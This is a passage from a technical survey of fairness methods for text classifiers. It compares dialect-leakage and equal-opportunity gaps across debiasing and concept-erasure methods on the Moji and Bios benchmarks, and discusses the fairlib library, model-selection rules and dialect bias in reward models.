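In the nurse and surgeon test, the gap fell to 4.9, but leakage remained at 85.6% because profession predicts gender. In the training data, 91% of the nurses are women and 85% of the surgeons are men, so guessing "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon is right 88% of the time. A hidden layer that identifies the profession will therefore reveal gender at about that rate, even if it contains nothing else about gender. Leakage can approach 50% only on data where the task label and the protected attribute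 are unrelated, as in Moji's test set.

### Does less leakage mean a smaller gap?

Measuring leakage is difficult, as Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018. They trained a sentiment model against an adversary on balanced tweets until the adversary's accuracy at predicting dialect was 49.0%, no better than chance. A new attacker with the same architecture, trained afterwards on the same data, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in training. Without any adversary, the figure was 64.5%, so adversarial training had removed some of the dialect information, but much less than one would infer from the adversary's accuracy.

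New attackers also recovered dialect from the training tweets, so overfitting did not explain the difference. Rare words may be part of the explanation. Tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which they disagreed, and a rare word receives few updates that could remove its association with a dialect. On skewed data, one adversary reduced leakage from 73.5% to 60.6%, and five adversaries reduced it to 58.6%.

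Elazar and Goldberg write that removing dialect information completely would guarantee equal opportunity on their balanced data, and so a gap of 0. This is true if no attacker can recover dialect even among tweets of the same sentiment, because predictions made from such a representation cannot differ between the dialects within a class. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), who study medical imaging, likewise distinguish representations independent of a protected attribute overall from those independent of it within each class.

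A leakage of 50% over all tweets does not guarantee a small gap between dialects. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of AAE-like tweets and 50% of SAE-like tweets in both sentiment classes. On balanced data it labels half of each dialect's tweets happy, so dialect can't be inferred from its predictions, even though its accuracy differs by 40 points between the dialects.

A model whose hidden layer leaks more dialect information can still make fairer predictions, because the final layer may not use that information. In the experiments with diverse adversaries, Han and colleagues found a hidden-layer leakage of 66.6% for INLP and 84.5% for diverse adversaries, yet INLP's gap was nearly twice as large.

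Leakage at the output follows the gap much more closely, but this is mostly arithmetic. Let $d_{\text{happy}}$ be the model's advantage on AAE-like tweets in the happy class and $d_{\text{sad}}$ its advantage on SAE-like tweets in the sad class. An attacker who sees only the predicted sentiment, and guesses AAE for happy and SAE for sad, is right on a balanced test set with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{d_{\text{happy}}+d_{\text{sad}}}{4}$$

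For the standard model, with differences of 31.8 and 48.4 points, this gives 70.1%, exactly the output leakage that Han and colleagues measured. It gives 66.5% for INLP, where they measured 66.2%, and 58.3% for diverse adversaries, where they measured 61.1%. Output leakage is therefore largely another measure of the gap, so it is more informative to compare the gap with leakage at the hidden layer.

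Shen and colleagues made that comparison for eight models in 2022, with five runs each. They used non-linear attackers, which recovered dialect from the standard model with 87% to 88% accuracy, against 84.8% for a linear one. Besides the methods already described, they included FairBatch, which adjusts how often training samples each group, and EO-GLB, which penalises differences in loss between groups. They also split the contrastive method in two. One version contrasts dialects across all tweets, as in 2021, and the other only within each sentiment class, which matches what the gap measures. These are the Moji results, with their fairness scores converted to gaps:

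| | Accuracy | Gap | Leakage, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 72.3 | 38.8 | 87.9 |
| INLP | 73.3 | 14.4 | 86.7 |
| Diverse adversaries | 75.6 | 9.6 | 78.8 |
| Gated model, balanced training | 76.2 | 9.9 | 100.0 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 | 9.4 | 88.4 |
| EO-GLB | 75.2 | 9.9 | 85.7 |
| Contrastive, all tweets | 75.8 | 11.9 | 54.2 |
| Contrastive, within sentiment | 74.1 | 15.9 | 80.1 |

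FairBatch has the smallest gap but leaks as much as the standard model. The gated model receives the dialect label as an input, so an attacker can always recover it, but its gap is smaller than either contrastive version's. INLP reduces the gap by 24 points and leakage by only one point. Its leakage was low in the earlier experiments because they used linear attackers, the only kind it guards against.

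The contrastive method withstood the stronger attackers, with leakage of 54.2%. On Bios it again had the lowest leakage, at 76.3% against 98.0% for the standard model. But it also had the largest gap there, at 15.7, compared with 9.6 for the gated model.

To summarise the relationship, Shen and colleagues grouped the models into five families, fitted a normal distribution to each family's results and drew 20,000 random points from each distribution. The correlation between low leakage and a small gap was 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on Bios. These figures look more precise than they are, because all 100,000 points derive from eight models. With so few models, even a fairly strong correlation in either direction could go undetected. The individual cases are better evidence, because one model that leaks everything and has a small gap refutes the claim that a small gap requires low leakage.

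In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) reach a similar conclusion about a different kind of encoded bias. They show that a language model's associations between protected attributes and value-laden terms, such as slurs or prestigious job titles, can be independent of how evenly the model performs across groups.

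### Newer methods that erase dialect

More recent work has focused on concept erasure, which removes an attribute from existing representations so that even non-linear attackers cannot recover it. Researchers often test these methods on tweets from the DIAL corpus, but not on the skewed Moji benchmark.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, used 176,000 tweets, balanced for both sentiment and dialect, and a version of DeepMoji fine-tuned for sentiment. Their method, LEOPARD, projects each vector onto a smaller number of dimensions, chosen so that the two dialect groups have the same distribution there. It measures the difference between the distributions as

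$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(s,s')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,s)]$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are projected AAE-like tweets, $s$ and $s'$ are projected SAE-like tweets, and $k$ is a measure of similarity. The value is zero when tweets are as similar across the groups as within them. A two-stage version first removes everything that a linear classifier could use. The paper compares LEOPARD with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train neural networks to spread out the vectors within each group:

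| | Dialect recovered by attacker | Sentiment accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 88.0 | 75.8 | 15.0 |
| FaRM | 53.7 | 73.9 | 7.1 |
| KRaM | 53.7 | 73.9 | 6.6 |
| LEOPARD, two-stage, 15 dimensions | 57.2 | 70.2 | 5.1 |
| LEOPARD, one-stage, 15 dimensions | 56.8 | 67.4 | 4.2 |

Erasure made predictions fairer in this experiment. Lower accuracy accounts for part of the improvement, but replacing enough of the original predictions with coin flips to lower accuracy to 67.4% would have reduced the gap only to about 10, so most of the fall to 4.2 is a real gain in fairness. However, LEOPARD has a smaller gap than KRaM even though it leaks more dialect information. Keeping 75 dimensions instead of 15 in the two-stage version preserves more accuracy (73.5%) but leaves a gap of 10.1.

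The training data is balanced, so there is no correlation between sentiment and dialect for a model to exploit. The starting gap of 15 is similar to the gap that remains on Moji when the training data is without skew. The experiment therefore does not show whether erasure can undo the much larger gap that a skewed training set produces.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, used another version of the data, in which 63.1% of the tweets are SAE-like and 54.6% are happy. They represented the tweets with BERT, a general-purpose language model, instead of DeepMoji. An encoder $e$ compresses each vector $x$ into a code, and a decoder $d$ reconstructs $x$ from the code and the dialect label $c$:

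$$\mathcal{L}=\left\|x-d(e(x),c)\right\|^2+\lambda\,\text{HSIC}(e(x),c)$$

The first term rewards codes that preserve information. The decoder receives the dialect label separately, so the code does not need to contain it. The second term penalises statistical dependence between the code and the dialect label, as measured by HSIC.

Three kinds of non-linear attacker recovered dialect from the codes with 62.4% to 64.1% accuracy, while always answering "SAE" would score 63.1%. Sentiment accuracy on the same codes was 62.1% to 67.2%, depending on the classifier. When neither method used sentiment labels for the erasure, this method kept sentiment accuracy at roughly 70% with a gap of about 4 points, compared with about 60% for Obliviator, the strongest earlier method.

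The codes still contain a trace of dialect, even though attackers could predict it only at chance level. Simai and colleagues tested directly whether the codes and dialect labels were independent, using 20 separate samples of tweets. With 1,000 tweets per sample, they detected no dependence in any sample. With 5,000, they detected it in 10, where about one would be expected by chance.

### When erasure is worth having

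The best argument for erasure is that once the dialect information is gone, no later classifier can use it, whatever its task. A gap can only be measured for a known task, and an organisation that shares text representations may not know what others will predict from them. Saillenfest and Lemberger designed LEOPARD for this situation.

Privacy is another reason to hide dialect, since a model can treat two groups equally and still expose which group a writer belongs to, as the gated model does. Partial erasure offers little protection. Han and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tested in 2021 provided meaningful privacy. Erasure also protects only people whose original text stays private, because anyone who has the tweet can infer the dialect from its words.

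Erasing dialect to make predictions fairer also removes information about sentiment when the two overlap. For example, if speakers of two dialects express happiness with different words, removing every trace of dialect removes some evidence of happiness. Simai and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in which the protected attribute depended on one of three hidden variables. The stronger the dependence, the more information about that variable their method lost, while information about the other two remained almost intact. In their ethics statement, they write that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee" and warn that too little of it can give a false sense of protection.

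The choice of method therefore depends on what an organisation releases. If it shares representations, the contrastive method's low leakage (54.2% on Moji) justifies a slightly larger gap. An organisation that releases only sentiment predictions gains nothing from removing dialect information from the hidden layer, so it can choose a method by accuracy and gap.

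## The fairlib library and the re-run of competing methods

Researchers have reported very different Moji scores for the same method, such as gaps of 18.5 and 30.6 for diverse adversaries. In *FairLib* (2022), Han, Shen and colleagues blamed such discrepancies on inconsistent training and inconsistent rules for choosing the final model. They released fairlib, an open-source Python library that runs competing methods under the same rules, and used it to re-run eight debiasing methods on Moji. In the re-run, diverse adversaries had a gap of 9.6, and seven of the eight methods scored within about three points of each other on fairness.

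### What the library contains

Fairlib has four modules. The data module loads the inputs, task labels and protected attributes, and applies any balancing. The model module contains the classifier and the methods that act during or after training. The evaluation module counts how often each group receives each possible prediction, and calculates accuracy and fairness from these counts. The analysis module selects models and produces tables and plots.

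The library has 14 debiasing methods, and users can combine them in a single run:

| Stage | Number | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | Four ways of balancing groups, classes or both |
| During training | 8 | One adversary; several adversaries; diverse adversaries; adversaries that also receive the true label; gated model; FairBatch; contrastive learning; EO-CLA |
| After training | 2 | INLP; soft gates |

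EO-CLA comes from Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the two groups have different losses within a class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}+\lambda\sum_y\sum_g\left|\mathcal{L}_{y,g}-\mathcal{L}_y\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{y,g}$ is the average loss for class $y$ and group $g$, and $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the average loss for the whole class. With two groups, this amounts to adding $\lambda$ to the weight of the group with the higher loss and subtracting $\lambda$ from the weight of the other. On skewed Moji data, happy SAE-like tweets would start with a weight of $0.1+\lambda$ and happy AAE-like tweets with $0.4-\lambda$. A $\lambda$ of 0.15 makes these weights equal, as in balanced training. A larger $\lambda$ gives the disadvantaged group more weight than the other until its loss is no longer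 higher. This may explain why EO-CLA left a smaller gap than reweighting in the experiments of Shen and colleagues (10.8 against 14.7).

In *fairlib*, the preprint of the FairLib paper, Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) compared their own library with two older toolkits. At the time, AI Fairness 360 worked with scikit-learn, a library for classical machine learning. It did not support PyTorch, the neural network framework behind fairlib, or graphics processors. Fairlearn also relied mainly on scikit-learn and offered four debiasing algorithms.

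The developers planned to keep adding methods, but development seems to have stopped. The public code repository, Libr-AI's *fairlib* (2022), had not changed since June 2023 as of April 2025, when an index of open-source projects last checked it. In October 2026, PyPI's *fairlib* page still listed version 0.1.0 as the latest release.

### A Moji run from data to selected model

Han and colleagues describe their settings for Moji in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*. The library loads the tweets as DeepMoji vectors and trains a small classifier on them, as in the earlier experiments. Training uses batches of 1,024 tweets, so one pass through the 100,000 training tweets takes 98 updates. Training stops after 100 passes, or earlier if five passes in a row bring no improvement on the development set.

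The researchers then tuned the strength of each debiasing method. For a single adversary, they tried 60 values of $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 1,000. For diverse adversaries, they also tried 60 values of the diversity penalty between 0.1 and 100,000. FairBatch and the two EO methods received 40 trials each. Balanced training has no strength setting, so it needs far less computation to tune.

For each run, the analysis module picks the training pass with the best combination of accuracy and fairness on the development set. The researchers use the same criterion to choose between settings, and report average test results over five random seeds. This selection, like the tuning of the soft gates, depends on balanced development tweets with dialect labels, which anyone with only skewed data would lack.

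### Results of the re-run

Fairlib's default criterion is the distance to the optimum (DTO), the straight-line distance between a model's scores and an ideal model with 100% accuracy and a fairness score of 100:

$$\text{DTO}=\sqrt{(100-\text{accuracy})^2+(100-\text{fairness})^2}$$

The standard model has 72.30% accuracy and a fairness score of 61.19, so its DTO is $\sqrt{27.70^2+38.81^2}=47.68$. A lower DTO is better. The last column of the table shows how much each method's DTO improved on the result in an earlier paper.

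| | Accuracy | Fairness | DTO | Improvement in DTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 72.3 | 61.2 | 47.68 | 0.56 |
| Balanced training | 75.4 | 87.8 | 27.49 | 6.25 |
| One adversary | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.59 | 7.37 |
| Diverse adversaries | 75.6 | 90.4 | 26.27 | 5.23 |
| Diverse adversaries with true label | 75.0 | 90.9 | 26.60 | 0.00 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 | 90.6 | 26.67 | 1.99 |
| Contrastive learning | 75.7 | 87.8 | 27.15 | 0.73 |
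| EO-CLA | 75.3 | 89.2 | 26.97 | 0.25 |
| INLP | 73.3 | 85.6 | 30.30 | 15.90 |

The re-run reverses the contrastive paper's main comparison. That paper reported a gap of 13.9 for contrastive learning and 30.6 for diverse adversaries, while fairlib gives 12.2 and 9.6. Contrastive learning's result changed little, so the reversal comes almost entirely from the better result for diverse adversaries. Their accuracy also rose by about a point, so the earlier search had probably missed better settings.

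The lead of diverse adversaries over a single adversary shrank from 3.7 points in 2021 to 1.1, which is about the size of the sampling error from the test tweets. In *Systematic Evaluation*, the single adversary scored higher on fairness, with 90.4 against 89.9. Extra adversaries therefore bring no reliable gain in fairness on Moji over a well-tuned single adversary, but they made fairness vary less than a third as much between seeds in both experiments.

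The gap under balanced training fell from 21.5 to about 12, although the method has no debiasing strength to tune. Ordinary choices, such as the learning rate and which training pass to keep, probably account for much of this improvement. On Bios, where reweighting had lowered accuracy in the original paper, fairlib's balanced training raised accuracy from 82.3% to 83.8% and had the best DTO of all the methods. Contrastive learning had a worse DTO than the standard model.

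INLP improved most but remained last among the debiasing methods. Its score comes from one run because its results for a given number of rounds depend heavily on the random seed, as Shen and colleagues explain. The single INLP run in *Systematic Evaluation* had nearly the same accuracy, but its fairness score was 3.6 points lower, at 82.0.

The re-run was not independent. Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn, two of fairlib's developers, co-wrote the papers behind eight of its 14 methods. However, the re-run overturned one of their own results, from the contrastive paper.

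### What DTO rewards

Seven of the eight debiasing methods have a DTO between 26.27 and 27.49. Sampling error from the test tweets gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.6. Part of this error cancels out when methods are compared, because all were tested on the same tweets, but the ranking of these seven is still little evidence that one is better than another.

DTO also gives accuracy more weight than its symmetrical formula suggests. No method comes close to 100% accuracy on Moji, so most of the distance to the ideal point is due to the shortfall in accuracy. For diverse adversaries, one more point of accuracy lowers DTO by 0.93, while one more point of fairness lowers it by 0.37. Setting the ideal point at the best accuracy that models reach would give fairness more weight.

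*Balancing out Bias* used such an ideal point. Its score of 0.261 for the standard model fits a calculation that first divides accuracy and fairness by the best values in that comparison, 74.9 and 92.9:

$$\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{71.6}{74.9}\right)^2+\left(1-\frac{69.0}{92.9}\right)^2}\approx0.261$$

Neither the scale nor the ideal point matches fairlib's, so DTO scores from the two papers are not comparable.

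### Changing the selection rule

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, tested whether the rule for selecting a model affects which method wins. They used a version of Bios with four groups, which combine gender with whether a person comes from a wealthy country. They took models that fairlib had already trained, selected one per method under each of seven rules, and compared the selected models by their DTO on the test set:

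| Selection rule | INLP | One adversary | Diverse adversaries | Adversary with true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 |
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 |
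| Highest fairness, accuracy down at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down at most 10 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Each of the four methods wins under at least one selection rule, so a researcher could make any of them look best by choosing the rule. Selecting for fairness alone can also produce a useless model. Under that rule, INLP scored a perfect 100 for fairness but was only 29.8% accurate. Professors make up 29.9% of the training set, so this model probably labels everyone a professor.

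As an alternative to selecting a single model, Han and colleagues propose measuring the area under a method's whole curve of accuracy against fairness. Diverse adversaries score 44.5 on this measure, just ahead of the adversary with the true label at 44.0. Because the full area also counts performance at unacceptable levels of accuracy, the researchers offer a version that covers only an acceptable range.

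### Changing the training data

The composition of the training data matters too. In *Systematic Evaluation*, Han and colleagues retrained eight debiasing methods on different mixtures of Moji tweets and kept the balanced test set fixed. They mixed the original distribution $P$ with a balanced distribution $Q$:

$$P'=(1-\alpha)P+\alpha Q$$

On Moji, the share of happy tweets that are AAE-like is $0.8-0.3\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the usual skew, 1 gives balanced data, and 2 reverses the skew, so that 20% of happy tweets are AAE-like. When half of the training tweets were happy, all the methods except INLP performed about equally well at every level of skew.

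Differences were larger when the sentiment classes were unequal. With 90% happy tweets, reweighting and EO-GLB had the best accuracy and DTO at every level of skew. Both correct for the size of the sentiment classes as well as for dialect. Down-sampling, as the researchers applied it, balances the dialects within each class but leaves 90% of the tweets happy. The classifier then tends to predict "happy" too often on a test set that is half sad. The advantage of reweighting and EO-GLB therefore depends partly on the balanced test set.

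The ranking changed again on other tasks. On Bios, adversarial training worked best when the researchers varied only the gender balance within professions, and FairBatch failed with an error when one group was nearly empty. INLP, the weakest method on Moji, best predicted how positive 2,883 Facebook posts were, with the author's gender as the protected attribute. Its predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the standard model, and were also the fairest. Han and colleagues suggest that a simple linear method suits such a small dataset and that the deeper methods overfit.

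### Later methods and language models

Later researchers have used fairlib's datasets and scores to test new methods. Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Text Classification with Wasserstein Independence*, first train a network to predict dialect and freeze it. They then train a sentiment classifier with a penalty for any dependence between the two networks' hidden vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}+\beta\,W_1\big(p(z_y,z_s),\,p(z_y)\,p(z_s)\big)$$

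Here $z_y$ is the sentiment network's vector for a tweet and $z_s$ is the dialect network's. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ compares real pairs, whose vectors come from the same tweet, with random pairs, which combine vectors from random tweets. It is zero when the two vectors are independent. A third network estimates the distance by learning to score real pairs higher than random ones.

On Moji, this method reached 75.2% accuracy and a fairness score of 91.4, the highest fairness in the comparison. FairBatch came second with 90.6, but the 0.8-point gap is smaller than the standard error from the test tweets. Dialect leakage was 86.9%, almost the same as the standard model's 87.9%, so the penalty had removed little dialect information from the hidden layer.

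The method's main advantage is that it needs few labels for the protected attribute. On Bios, Leteno and colleagues trained the gender network on 1% of the training set, or on different datasets, with similar results. They did not try transferring a network from another dataset to Moji, which would have required a second dataset with the same dialect labels.

Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) extended the theory and added competitors in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*. The Wasserstein method's accuracy and fairness on Moji are the same in both papers, but its DTO rose from 1.17 to 4.29. Both papers base the ideal point on the best scores in their comparison, and the new one includes DAFair, which has 79.5% accuracy but a fairness score of only 73.1. Judging by the reported scores, DAFair raised the ideal accuracy from 76.2% to 79.5%. As a result, the Wasserstein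 method fell from first place to behind diverse adversaries and the gated model with balanced training, although the accuracy and fairness scores of all three were unchanged.

Selecting by DTO also produced a useless model in this study. With a very weak penalty ($\beta=0.1$), the selected classifier had a fairness score of 99.5 but an accuracy of 50.4%, little better than a coin flip. Another model from the same setting had 73.0% accuracy and a fairness score of 68.5. With fairlib's ideal point of 100 for both scores, this second model would have the lower, and therefore better, DTO (41.5 against 49.6). With an ideal point of 76% accuracy and 100 fairness, the first model would have the lower DTO (25.6 against 31.6).

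Leteno and colleagues also replaced BERT with text vectors from a model built on Mistral-7B, a large language model, but only on Bios. The standard model's accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.5%, while its fairness score rose only from 85.1 to 86.1. They left Moji out because they had its DeepMoji vectors but not the raw tweets. This makes DAFair's Moji result puzzling, since the paper labels it as fine-tuned BERT, which would need the text.

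Testing a language model on this task therefore requires the tweets themselves. Roy and Javed (2025), in *NLP Bias and African American English*, set out to run such a test on the TwitterAAE corpus with two language models with public weights, GPT-OSS and Gemma, and two older tools, VADER and RoBERTa. They wanted to find out whether these systems consistently misclassify the sentiment of AAE tweets, for example by labeling neutral or positive ones negative.

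Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested for dialect bias in reward models, newer systems that score a chatbot's possible answers during training. They compared texts in African American Language with matching texts in White Mainstream English, so differences in topic affect the results less than they do on Moji. The reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the African American Language texts, and frequently gave those texts lower scores. They also favoured replies in White Mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American Language.
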